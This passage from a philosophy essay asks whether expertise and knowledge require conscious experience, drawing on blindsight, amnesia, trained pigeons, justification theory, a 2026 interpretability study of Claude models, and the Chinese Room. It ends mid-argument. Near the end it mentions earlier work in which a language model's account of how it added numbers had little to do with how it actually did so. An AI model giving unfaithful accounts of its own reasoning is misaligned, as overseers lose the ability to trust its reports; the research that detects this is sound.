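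GY's reports change with the question. Stoerig and Barth flashed bright spots across his visual field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He pressed for almost nothing in the blind area. When they told him to press if he was *aware* of something, he pressed for spots across large parts of that area. Another patient, SL, had to label her answers "seen" or "guessed", and a later test on a four-point scale suggested that some of the guesses had come with a weak experience. When she reported no experience at all, she did no better than chance. *Seeing without Seeing?* describes a patient called GR, whose blindsight also seemed to disappear when she could report degrees of awareness. According to *Area V5*, GY was aware of fast, high-contrast movement and able to judge its direction, but neither aware of slow movement nor able to judge its direction.

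Two results are harder for Phillips to explain. One is that, with stationary targets, GY did better at choosing between intervals than his yes-or-no answers predicted, even after a correction for his criterion for saying yes. *The nature of blindsight* presents the case that some information influences GY's guesses without ever reaching consciousness. Phillips answers that if GY's criterion drifted from trial to trial, his yes-or-no sensitivity would look lower than it was. He adds that the pattern of GY's successive answers is consistent with such drift.

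In the other experiment, GY had to choose the part of the display where a pattern had *not* appeared. On 62% of high-contrast trials, he chose the part where it had appeared, almost as often as when the experimenters asked him to find it (64%). If he had consciously seen the pattern, he should have been able to avoid it. Phillips suggests that GY kept choosing the stronger signal unless he thought he had seen the pattern, and that he rarely thought so. This would explain the results, but only if GY followed that rule.

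Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that a criterion can belong to perception and not only to the decision about what to report. A signal below a perceptual criterion would be unconscious, even if it could guide a guess. They accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but hold that in other cases patients are much less aware than their sensitivity would suggest.

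The dispute was still open at the end of 2025. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a commentary that cites work from that November, Phillips says that researchers still widely interpret blindsight as unconscious perception, and predicts that better experiments alone won't change many minds. Both sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree about how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness, and about whether there can be experience without access. According to some theories, activity in the visual areas can produce experience that the person can't report. On those theories, GY's denials are evidence about his access consciousness but much weaker evidence about his phenomenal consciousness.

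Blindsight is therefore weak support for the claim that competence is possible without experience. TN's failure to report the 64 circles doesn't settle whether he saw them, since a yes-or-no test is especially likely to miss weak vision in someone who is cautious about saying yes. The competence is also narrower than popular accounts suggest. GY could tell red patches from blue ones 92% of the time, but when he opened his eyes only after the patch had appeared, he scored 48%, no better than chance. He seems to have been responding to how striking the sudden change was rather than to the colour. If so, his correct answers were based on something other than what he was asked about, like those of the reader who flags the right breast but marks the wrong spot.

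### Grasping without seeing shape

Patient DF lost the ability to recognise shapes by sight after carbon monoxide poisoning, although she could still see colours and textures. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her rectangular blocks that had the same area but different widths. She couldn't say whether two blocks had the same shape, and when she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap was unrelated to the width. Yet when she reached to pick up a block, her fingers opened in proportion to its width before she touched it. She could also turn a card to the right angle to post it through a slot, though she couldn't report the slot's angle. Goodale and Milner concluded that one visual pathway supports conscious perception and another guides action.

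Touch might have helped DF match her grip to objects. In 2012 Thomas Schenk used a mirror so that she reached for a block she could see but not feel, and her grip no longer matched its width. Robert Whitwell and colleagues later had her feel a block of constant width while they varied the width of the block she saw. Her grip followed the visible block, so she can't have got its width from touch, although she may need to touch something at the end of the reach to grasp normally. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that we should assume perception is conscious until the evidence forces us to think otherwise, and discusses vision that guides action as part of that case.

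DF's grasping is better evidence than GY's guesses in one respect, because she fits her grip correctly to a block whose shape she gets wrong when asked. But she consciously sees that there is a block and where it is, and is unaware only of its shape. The information about shape also guides her fingers without giving her an answer to any question, so her ability is less like reading a mammogram than GY's is.

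### Learning without remembering

H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see the star and his arm only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done the task before and it did not even feel familiar.

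Other patients show similar learning. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* reviews studies of people with a severe memory disorder that usually follows long-term alcohol misuse and vitamin deficiency. These patients often learned movements as quickly and as well as healthy people, but they were slower and made more errors at first when they had to learn a sequence. Many of the studies were small or had no control group.

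Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Mark Gluck extended this research from movement to judgement in 1994. Volunteers predicted rain or sunshine from combinations of cards, each of which was an imperfect guide to the weather. Over about the first 50 trials, amnesic patients improved at much the same rate as healthy volunteers, although they remembered less about the session. With longer training, the healthy volunteers did better. Critics later found that healthy people often know fairly well which cards they are relying on, so the learning may be less unconscious than it seemed. This task resembles screening much more than tracing a star does, because the volunteer learns from feedback to classify uncertain evidence.

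All of these patients had conscious experience while they performed the tasks. H.M. saw the star, the pencil and his mistakes, but he did not remember learning the task. His case shows that people can keep an ability without knowing how they acquired it.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, deny that H.M. had even acquired a skill. Each day someone told him what to do, and he used that information while he worked. They point to an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could figure out without instructions. The patients' movements improved across days, but only because the experimenters explained the tools again each time. A tennis player who needed constant reminders of what a racket is and the aim of the game would hardly be skilled at tennis.

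The daily instructions don't explain H.M.'s improvement, since he received instructions on the first day too. Stanley and Krakauer accept this and call what improved "motor acuity", the smoothness and consistency of a movement. They compare the improvement to sharper eyesight. In their view, skill requires both acuity and knowledge of facts, such as what to do to start the activity, and this knowledge grows with practice. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that Stanley and Krakauer's argument makes skill depend on knowledge only by first treating them as separate kinds of thing. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport*, finds the argument compelling and applies it to top athletes.

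Stanley and Krakauer's distinction between skill and acuity counts against premise 2, that a learned, flexible capacity is know-how. They deny that getting better at telling the angles of lines apart is a skill, but they count radiology as one because a radiologist weighs the evidence and decides. A program that only turns pixels into a score would have something like acuity. However, Stanley and Krakauer do not base the distinction on conscious experience. They treat knowledge as a state with propositional content that can guide action, and they see no reason why the knower must be able to put it into words.

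### Pigeons that sort cancer images

H.M. understood his instructions each day, though he later forgot them, but pigeons can learn to classify medical images without any instructions. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, showed the birds microscope images of breast tissue on a touchscreen. After pecking at an image, a bird chose between a blue and a yellow button, one for benign tissue and the other for malignant, and received a food pellet if it chose correctly.

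Four birds trained on colour images, and their accuracy rose from chance to 85% after 15 days. Each bird had trained on only 24 images and might have memorised them, so the team mixed in 24 that it had never seen. Any answer to a new image earned food, so the birds could not learn the right answers during the test. They classified 85% of the new images correctly, compared with 87% of the familiar ones.

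The team trained another four birds on images with colour differences removed and brightness differences reduced. These birds learned the training images just as well but classified only about 70% of new ones correctly, so colour and brightness had helped the first group to generalise. When the team combined these four birds' votes, the flock reached an AUC of 0.99, while the individual birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85. The birds had already trained on all those images, so the 0.99 doesn't show how well the flock would classify new ones.

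The birds found mammograms harder. In one task, four birds learned to detect microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. After the first day of testing, they averaged 84% on familiar images and 72% on new ones. In a second task, four birds had to distinguish malignant masses from benign ones. Radiologists were about 80% accurate on the same set of images. After 80 days, two birds had reached about 80% on their training images and the other two about 60%. On new images the birds averaged 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four, so even the two best had only memorised the training images.

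The failure shows why premise 1 has to require a flexible capacity. On their training images, the best birds in the mass task did nearly as well as the birds that had learned to sort tissue, but only the tissue birds could sort new images. The benign image that gave the tissue birds the most trouble was densely packed with cells and could look like a sheet of cancer at low magnification. The pigeons had learned only which patterns go with food, whereas a pathologist knows why crowded cells are suspicious and when they are harmless.

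The birds were therefore competent without understanding medicine. The experiment is not evidence for competence without conscious experience, because pigeons may well be conscious. Unlike the mammogram system, they also had an aim, although it was to eat rather than to find cancer. Whether this amounts to skill is a separate question, and Stanley and Krakauer are agnostic about whether animals have skills at all.

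### Dennett on competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that most of nature resembles these pigeons in having what he called "competence without comprehension". He set out the idea in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) and at greater length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He starts with Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that Darwin's theory had an absurd consequence, that something could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett replies that this is true and was Darwin's great discovery, since natural selection produces wings and eyes without understanding anything.

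Dennett credits Alan Turing with a similar discovery about arithmetic. When Turing described his computing machine in 1936, "computers" were people who did calculations for a living, and employers wanted them to understand arithmetic. Turing showed that a machine could calculate by following simple steps without knowing what a number is. Dennett also gives the example of lifts, which human operators once ran by following rules they understood. Engineers then built the same rules into automatic controls that understand nothing.

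A lift's designers understood its rules, so someone might object that its competence still depends on their comprehension. Dennett's biological examples avoid this objection. A termite mound can look remarkably like the Sagrada Família, Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had plans and could explain them, but no termite has a plan of the mound, and nobody designed the termites. There are still good reasons for the mound's structure, which Dennett calls "free-floating rationales" because they explain it without anyone having thought of them. A trained image classifier falls somewhere between the lift and the termites, because its engineers understand the training procedure but did not write the rules that the network learned.

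Dennett thinks that comprehension is real, comes in degrees, and consists of many competences working together. In his view, it developed late, out of competences that came first, and people have so much of it largely because culture gave them words and other tools for thinking.

Dennett's thesis supports premise 1, that a system without understanding can reliably get things right. It does not establish premise 3, that know-how is knowledge, and it does not separate competence from experience. Dennett rejected zombies as incoherent because he thought that a being that did everything a conscious person does would be conscious. He would not have accepted an argument that assumes a perfect performer might lack experience.

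### The conscious person around the unconscious process

Termites and lifts may have no experience, but their competence is far from expert judgement. The patients come much closer to it, but they are all conscious people, and the process that may be unconscious is only one part of what each of them does. Even if GY experiences nothing when the circle appears, he still hears the question, understands it, wants to cooperate and decides which answer to give. TN agreed to walk down the corridor, DF meant to pick up the block, and H.M. tried to keep his pencil on the line.

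Someone who believes that only conscious subjects can know anything could therefore accept all these results and compare the unconscious process to digestion, which nobody counts as know-how. A defender of the argument can answer that GY's experience of the room doesn't tell him which interval contained the circle. If his answer shows know-how, the process that produces the correct answer doesn't seem to depend on the experiences he does have.

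But those experiences may help with the rest of the task. GY has an aim, understands what the experimenters are asking and can decide to stop. On strict theories, know-how requires abilities like these as well as accuracy. Studying patients can't show whether a being could have these abilities without any experience, because every patient has some experience while performing a task.

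## Justification and whether it needs consciousness

Some philosophers argue, without relying on such studies, that a being with no experience could not know anything. They accept that an unconscious system might be highly accurate, but they hold that knowledge requires justification and that justification ultimately comes from experience. If they are right, the mammogram system knows nothing, and a far more capable machine would also know nothing unless it had experiences.

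The argument concerns knowledge of facts, so it counts against a machine's know-how only if know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, as intellectualists hold. Even if they are wrong, the machine might not know that there is a tumour in the left breast.

### Where justification starts

James Pryor and Michael Huemer hold that some experiences justify beliefs immediately, meaning without help from your justification for any other belief. In an example Kriegel takes from Pryor, someone asks why you believe that Julius is in the room, and you answer that you are looking right at him. Pryor thinks this answer is good enough, and that you don't also need to believe your eyesight is trustworthy. You can still lose this justification, for instance by learning that you have taken LSD.

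Beliefs can't justify other beliefs in this way. The belief that the moon is made of cheese would justify you in believing that some heavenly body is made of a dairy product, but only if you were justified in believing the claim about the moon. Beliefs pass justification on, so something else has to supply it. Kriegel sets out what he calls the Justification Argument:

1. Having any justified beliefs requires having immediately justified beliefs.
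2. Having immediately justified beliefs requires phenomenal experiences.
3. So having any justified beliefs requires phenomenal experiences.

A radiologist's belief that there is a tumour rests partly on her beliefs about what tumours look like and partly on her belief that there is a white patch in this part of the scan. She is justified in believing that the patch is there because she sees it. The software calculates a score from the pixel values in many steps, and we are assuming that it has no visual experience at any of them.

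Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea behind premise 1, that a state can provide justification without needing any itself. Some philosophers hold instead that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Unconscious representations could presumably fit together too, so this view gives no obvious reason to require experience. Reliabilists usually object to premise 2.

### Reliability and the deceived twin

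Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Kriegel imagines a blindsight patient whose visual system reliably detects triangles and gives him true beliefs about them, although he never experiences a triangle. A reliabilist can say that his unconscious visual states justify those beliefs immediately. If the mammogram system has beliefs, at least those about the kinds of image it reads well could also be justified.

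Stewart Cohen raised the best-known objection, the new evil demon problem, in 1984. Imagine a twin whose experiences have always been exactly like yours, but who is a brain in a vat receiving false signals. The twin's beliefs about its surroundings are mostly false, so the processes that produce them are unreliable. Yet the twin seems just as justified as you are in believing, say, that there is a cup on the table. If so, justification can't be the same thing as reliability, and the experiences you share are an obvious candidate for what justifies you both.

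But you and the twin also have the same information available for reasoning and report, so the example can't show whether that information or your shared experience justifies your beliefs. It is a strong objection to reliabilism but a much weaker argument that justification requires experience.

Others deny that the twin is equally justified. Byrne (2021), in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, defends Timothy Williamson's thesis that a person's evidence is exactly what they know. Suppose a detective has good reason to think the undergardener committed a murder, but the butler did it. If the undergardener's guilt were part of her evidence, she could properly tell the medical examiner that he did it. But she will have to withdraw that claim when the truth comes out, even though nobody can blame her for making it. Byrne argues that people may properly assert anything in their evidence, and may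 properly assert only what they know, so evidence must be known.

Declan Smithies, the philosopher Byrne is criticising, knows that he teaches at Ohio State University. His twin in the vat teaches nowhere and so doesn't know this. On Byrne's view, the two therefore have different evidence, and if justification depends on evidence, they are not equally justified. Byrne's argument weakens the case for requiring experience, but it can't establish that an unconscious system knows anything, because on his view the system has evidence only if it already has knowledge.

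Kriegel suggests that both sides may be right about different kinds of justification. The blindsight patient's beliefs have third-person justification, because an informed observer can see that they come from a good process. The patient lacks first-person justification, because he can't appreciate this from his own point of view. The twin has only first-person justification. Kriegel tentatively accepts both kinds and restricts the Justification Argument to first-person justification.

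This restriction makes the argument easier to defend but a much weaker challenge to machine knowledge. The argument now concludes only that an unconscious system has no first-person justification. To show that the system knows nothing, someone must also show that knowledge requires that kind of justification. The twin example can't show this, because the twin's belief about the cup is false and so isn't knowledge on either account.

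Many reliabilists also think that justification is valuable only as a means to truth. Kriegel challenges this view by comparing two people who hold the same beliefs throughout their lives. One has weighed the evidence carefully, while the other has arrived at each belief by accident. The first life seems better, which suggests that justification matters for its own sake. But the second person lacks good reasoning rather than experience. An unconscious system that weighed evidence well would resemble the first person, unless weighing evidence itself requires experience.

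### The clairvoyant and the blindsight patient

Laurence BonJour gave another counterexample to reliabilism in 1980. In it, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, because Norman has no reason to trust it.

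In *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, Smithies imagines that a neuroscientist has secretly implanted a device in your brain while you were under anaesthetic. The device registers objects outside your field of vision. When you wake up, a doctor holds her hand behind your head and asks how many fingers she is holding up. You guess correctly, to your own surprise. Smithies thinks you didn't know the answer, because you had no reason to prefer it to any other. According to Berger, in *Consciousness and its place in epistemology*, Smithies thinks blindsight patients are in much the same position.

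Smithies starts with real blindsight patients, who tend not to form beliefs about the blind area until they learn that their guesses are reliable. Their caution seems entirely rational, since they have a problem with vision, not reasoning. But if unconscious perception justified them in believing that there was an X in the blind area, withholding that belief would be less than fully rational. Smithies compares it to a juror refusing to believe in a defendant's innocence despite conclusive evidence. He infers that unconscious perception doesn't justify the belief. He says the same about an imagined patient with "super-blindsight", who forms such beliefs spontaneously without having to guess.

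Smithies accepts that a patient who has learned about her accuracy can know what is in the blind area. She can reason as follows:

1. I am inclined to guess that there is an X in my blind field.
2. My guesses are generally reliable.
3. So there is probably an X there.

She knows the first premise by introspection, and the second from her record or from what the experimenters tell her. Unconscious perception causes her inclination to guess, but it isn't one of her reasons. Similarly, someone who reads a thermometer reasons from the number on the scale and needn't know how mercury expands. A radiologist could reason the same way from the software's score and its record, so her conclusion could be justified even if nothing inside the software was.

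In the discussion that followed, Jonathan Najenson objected that justification depends on all of a person's evidence. Perhaps unconscious perception gives the patient some evidence, but she has more evidence for withholding belief. This is a good objection, because she has excellent grounds for thinking that she can't see anything there, just as you know that people can't see behind their heads. In both cases, withholding belief could be rational even if the unconscious information provided some evidence. Norman is a better example for Smithies, because BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence against his power.

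Berger suggests another reply, that conscious perception may justify conscious beliefs while unconscious perception justifies conflicting unconscious ones. The patient would then be irrational, but nobody could blame her for it. This reply works only if some beliefs never become conscious, which Smithies denies. Berger goes further in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role* (2020), where he denies that perception has to be conscious to provide evidence and questions whether being conscious is enough.

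Smithies also has an argument that doesn't depend on how patients behave. Suppose unconscious perception could justify a patient's belief that there is an X without giving her any justification for thinking that it did. She might then be justified in believing "There is an X, and I have no justification for believing that there is." Smithies calls such claims "abominable conjunctions" and thinks nobody could be justified in believing one. Conscious perception avoids the problem because, when it seems to you that there is an X, you can tell by introspection that it seems so, and you can work out by reflection that this justifies the belief unless you have evidence to the contrary.

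Eric Thomson replied that the patient need only think, more modestly, that there is an X but she doesn't know whether she is justified in believing it. Smithies considers this unstable too, because someone who is agnostic about whether a belief is justified should give it up. That seems too strict, since people often keep a belief after forgetting how they came by it, and may have no settled view about how well they could defend it. Berger, too, wonders why rationality should rule out every mild inconsistency. Even so, the outright abominable conjunction sounds irrational, and a reliabilist has to explain why.

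Norman's case suggests an explanation. He is fully conscious, so his problem can't be that he lacks any experience. Suppose he keeps a notebook of his premonitions and finds that they nearly always come true. His next belief about the President will be reasonable, even though the premonition may feel the same as before. Before he kept the notebook, he lacked a reason to trust his power. Smithies would answer that the notebook supports only an inference, like the blindsight patient's, and that Norman has to read it consciously. The first point is fair, but the second assumes that a record can't justify the beliefs of anyone who processes it without experience, which is the question at issue.

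In the same discussion, Jessie Munton imagined a patient with super-blindsight who has a faint feeling whenever her unconscious vision is at work, and who learns that the feeling is a good guide. Smithies allows an inference from the feeling but denies that it could justify her belief directly, since a feeling of confidence can itself be unjustified. In his view, only perceptual experience with "presentational force" can provide direct justification. An experience has this force when it seems to put you in the presence of the things themselves, as seeing a cat does and imagining one doesn't. Munton suspected that something far simpler than such an experience could also justify a belief directly.

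### Beliefs and z-liefs

The reliabilist reply assumes that the system has beliefs to justify. Smithies, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, denies that an unconscious system could have any. He starts from the unconscious representations of grammar that help people understand sentences. Philosophers call these states subdoxastic because they guide processing without being beliefs. A linguist may come to believe, for theoretical reasons, that a grammatical rule is false while her brain still represents it. She is mistaken about grammar but not irrational, as she would be if she *believed* both that the rule held and that it didn't. Subdoxastic states are therefore not subject to the rational norms that apply to beliefs.

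Smithies thinks only consciousness can explain the difference. To believe something, he says, is to be disposed to judge consciously that it is so when you consider the question. Subdoxastic states involve no such disposition. The belief itself isn't an experience, since people keep their beliefs during dreamless sleep. But a zombie makes no conscious judgements, so it has no beliefs. It has at best "z-liefs", which can explain its behaviour but are not subject to norms of rationality and can't give it knowledge. Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion through a separate argument about the content of beliefs.

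In 1978 Stephen Stich proposed a different criterion, which Smithies calls inferential integration. Beliefs combine freely to produce new beliefs, whereas subdoxastic states are largely confined to their own subsystems. A grammatical rule in the linguist's brain helps her parse sentences but doesn't lead her to conclusions about anything else. If Stich is right, a zombie could have beliefs, because its states could combine just as ours do.

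Smithies tests the two criteria with a pair of cases where they yield different results. Two people, Anna and Ben, each have an unconscious representation of a certain grammatical rule, and each believes that if the rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken.

Anna accepts that if the rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. She is disposed to judge that the rule holds, but not to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Her representation of the rule is accessible to consciousness but isolated from her other beliefs. Smithies says she is irrational, because she accepts both premises and won't draw the conclusion. Her representation therefore commits her to the inference, so it must be a belief, although it doesn't meet Stich's criterion.

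Ben is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken but not to judge that the rule holds, so his representation of the rule is integrated but inaccessible. Smithies says that Ben is irrational too, because he draws a conclusion from a premise he isn't prepared to accept. The representation gives him no rational basis for the inference, so it isn't a belief, although it counts as one by Stich's criterion.

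The verdict on Ben is doubtful. A man might not admit, even to himself, that his marriage is over, but still start looking for a flat and stop planning the family holiday. We would naturally say that he believes it is over and can't face the fact. He may be irrational, but that could be because he refuses to acknowledge what he believes.

Anna's case is more convincing, since it is hard to deny that she should draw the conclusion. But her judgement that the rule holds is both an experience and something she can state and reason from, so we can't tell from her case which of these makes the judgement subject to rational norms. Someone who doubts that experience matters can accept Smithies's verdict and replace "disposed to judge consciously" with "disposed to judge in a way that makes the content available for reasoning and report".

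Raleigh, in *Book Symposium*, raises a further problem with defining belief by a disposition. A creature might be disposed to have experiences only in certain circumstances, which never arise. Smithies's definition seems to allow this creature genuine beliefs, even though, like a zombie, it never experiences anything. If so, beliefs differ from z-liefs by a disposition that may never produce an experience.

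*Comments on Smithies*, by Raleigh, also asks why Smithies lets zombies represent the world but not be rational. Smithies grants them representations because psychology needs unconscious representations to explain behaviour. Raleigh replies that we would need rationality just as much to explain a world of zombies. That world would contain lawyers with better and worse arguments and scientists who made better and worse use of their data. Economists would find rational choice theory as useful there as it is here. Raleigh says that if zombies have only a substitute for rationality, they should have only a substitute for representation as well.

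In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies answers a related question by separating causes from reasons. Z-liefs can cause a zombie to leave a burning house without giving it a reason to leave. Causes often aren't reasons, but Raleigh's example involves more than causes. To explain why one zombie scientist makes better predictions than another, we would have to say that her conclusions fit her data better. Smithies would have to describe that difference without the idea of a good reason, and it isn't obvious how he could.

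Raleigh's other worry concerns introspection, on which Smithies relies heavily. My justified belief that I am in pain should be based on the pain, and a belief based on something is usually caused in part by it. My zombie twin would form a matching state through the same physical causes, but with no pain. So the pain seems to play no part in causing my belief. David Chalmers has replied that such beliefs can relate to experience without being caused by it, which Raleigh considers a drawback. Smithies could respond differently, because he claims only that zombies are conceivable and stays neutral on whether they are possible. If they are impossible, my pain may be a physical process that causes my belief.

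### Whether access could do the same work

In a review of Smithies's 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, Howell argues that Smithies underestimates zombies. Someone with super-blindsight forms beliefs without knowing where they come from, but a zombie's perceptual states play the same role in its thinking that conscious perceptions play in ours. They affect it differently from states of imagination, and it can report that things seem a certain way. Howell asks why these states couldn't justify beliefs, since they have a functional equivalent of presentational force and lack only the experience that goes with it in us.

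This is a better reply than reliabilism, because it lets a defender of unconscious knowledge agree with Smithies about Norman. The zombie has access to something that supports its belief, and Norman does not. The zombie also doesn't have to accept an abominable conjunction, because it can register that there seems to be an X and work out that such seemings support belief unless there is evidence against them. Access consciousness would then provide the justification that Smithies attributes to experience. It would have to include access to one's own states as well as to the world.

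Smithies holds that unconscious states couldn't justify beliefs even if they were functionally identical to conscious ones. When people imagine perceiving without experience, they tend to feel that they would be guessing. Howell shares this intuition but distrusts it. He suspects that when we imagine a creature without experience, we also remove what experience does for it, and so picture something much less capable than a zombie. He adds that Smithies may still be right about us, since our justification may depend on experience even if a zombie's doesn't.

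Howell's reply can't help the mammogram system, because the system can't use its score in any further reasoning. Language models are better candidates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for something like access inside several of Anthropic's Claude models. The idea comes from global workspace theory, on which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

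A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through many layers of calculation. At every layer, a long list of numbers represents the model's current state. The researchers measured how a small change in that state would affect the model's output, both at once and later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

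Here *h* is the model's state, and *J*ₗ is a table of numbers that estimates how changes at layer *l* carry through to the final layer. The researchers used *J*ₗ to turn the state at any layer into a ranked list of words the model was disposed to say, whether or not it said them. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the state it picks out the J-space. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

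They then changed its contents. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represented "spider" without writing the word. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A further experiment separated reasoning and report from more automatic processing. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Across eight passages, the swap changed almost every answer that depended on reporting or reasoning about the language, but had little effect on how the model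 continued the text. Suppressing the J-space also largely destroyed the model's ability to answer questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before.

These results make access without experience a serious possibility for existing machines, whereas before it was discussed mostly in thought experiments. They also show something like the contrast between beliefs and subdoxastic states. The model may use the length of a line to decide where to break it without the number appearing in the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to blindsight. When someone asks for the length, the number appears there, and the model can report it or reason from it.

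Access to a representation doesn't by itself justify anything. After the swap, "ant" was as available to the model as "spider" had been, although nothing in the question supported it. On Howell's proposal, the model would also need some access to its own states and to whether they support its conclusions. In one experiment, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it detected. On most trials, it named the concept they had added. This is some evidence that the model has access to its own states, but reporting a thought is much less than judging whether the thought is well supported.

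Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything. They found that suppressing part of the J-space made a model use flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own processing and other people's experiences, such as waiting by the phone for bad news. So the J-space helps the model produce the language of experience, but this doesn't show that the model experiences anything. The method is also limited because it mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its word lists.

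Whether the findings bear on experience depends partly on one's theory of consciousness. They have no bearing on theories that require a particular physical structure or biological material. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of global workspace theory, hold that being conscious of information is the same as having it enter the workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the discovery a landmark but urge caution because the model lacks a body, lasting memories of events and much of the brain's self-sustaining activity. If their theory is right, a future machine with a full workspace would be conscious, so even if it knew a great deal, it would not be an example of knowledge without consciousness.

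They also point to earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. By Smithies's standard, this wouldn't by itself prevent the model from being justified in its answer, because he doesn't require people to know how their own minds work. He says that he can be justified in believing that the woman in front of him is his mother without knowing how his brain recognises faces. He would still require the model to see the numbers, though, and not merely process them.

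## Meaning and belief in systems that are not conscious

A radiologist's belief that there is a tumour in the left breast can be true or false because it is about that breast. If no state of a system that reads mammograms is about anything, none of its states can be true, so it can't know that the tumour is there. This is less of a problem for know-how, since an ability may not need to represent anything.

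Radiologists take the system's scores to be about cancer, so the scores have at least derived intentionality. When the software gives a high score, some pattern of activity inside the network drives it. The dispute over original intentionality is whether that pattern is itself about malignant tissue or only causes a number that people take to be about malignant tissue.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although this is not stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the story.

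Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he passes back the ones the rules specify. Without knowing it, he is receiving stories and questions and sending back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

His target is "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the narrow argument like this:

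1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle also gave a broader argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "Derivation from Axioms". It concerns meaning in general:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic: they specify operations on symbols by the symbols' shapes alone.
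2. Minds have contents, or semantics: their states are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room supports premise 3. Searle has all the syntax, but he doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". If he is right, M is about cancer only in the minds of the people who built or use the software.

Searle thinks machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that do. He thinks another machine could have intentionality if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but that a program alone can't supply them. His Chinese room argument doesn't show that meaning requires experience. The man in the room is fully conscious, so his failure to understand Chinese can't be due to a general lack of experience. Searle later described his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy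 notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this.

### The systems and robot replies

According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and his scrap paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle also rejects the claim that a part of the man would now understand it, because that part would know only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the part that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too.

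But something inside Searle might have an ability that he lacks. Jack Copeland gives the example of brain modules that solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although we couldn't solve them ourselves. Cole imagines people outside the room asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle or draw on his memories. If anyone understood them, it would be someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand is no evidence that nobody does. Searle can fairly reply that this gives us no reason to believe such a person exists. The systems reply therefore blocks his argument without establishing that programs understand anything.

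The robot reply puts the computer in a body with a television camera and moving limbs. Searle says that adding causal relations with the world to symbol manipulation already concedes his main point. He then imagines working inside the robot, where some of his symbols come from the camera and others move the limbs. He doesn't know this and still only follows the rules.

This answer is less convincing. Many philosophers are externalists about content, who think that what a state is about depends partly on its relations to things outside the thinker. People can have these relations without knowing it, so the man's ignorance of the camera doesn't show that the robot's states are about nothing. The mammogram system already has a simple relation of this kind, because its images depend on the tissue in front of an X-ray machine.

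### Bob Dylan and Robert Zimmerman

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that original intentionality comes from experience. They doubt that connections to the world could ever give an unconscious state a precise enough content. Kriegel explains why with the example of Bob Dylan, who was born Robert Zimmerman. Believing that Bob Dylan won the Nobel Prize is different from believing that Robert Zimmerman won it, and someone who doesn't know they are the same man could believe one without the other. The argument runs as follows:

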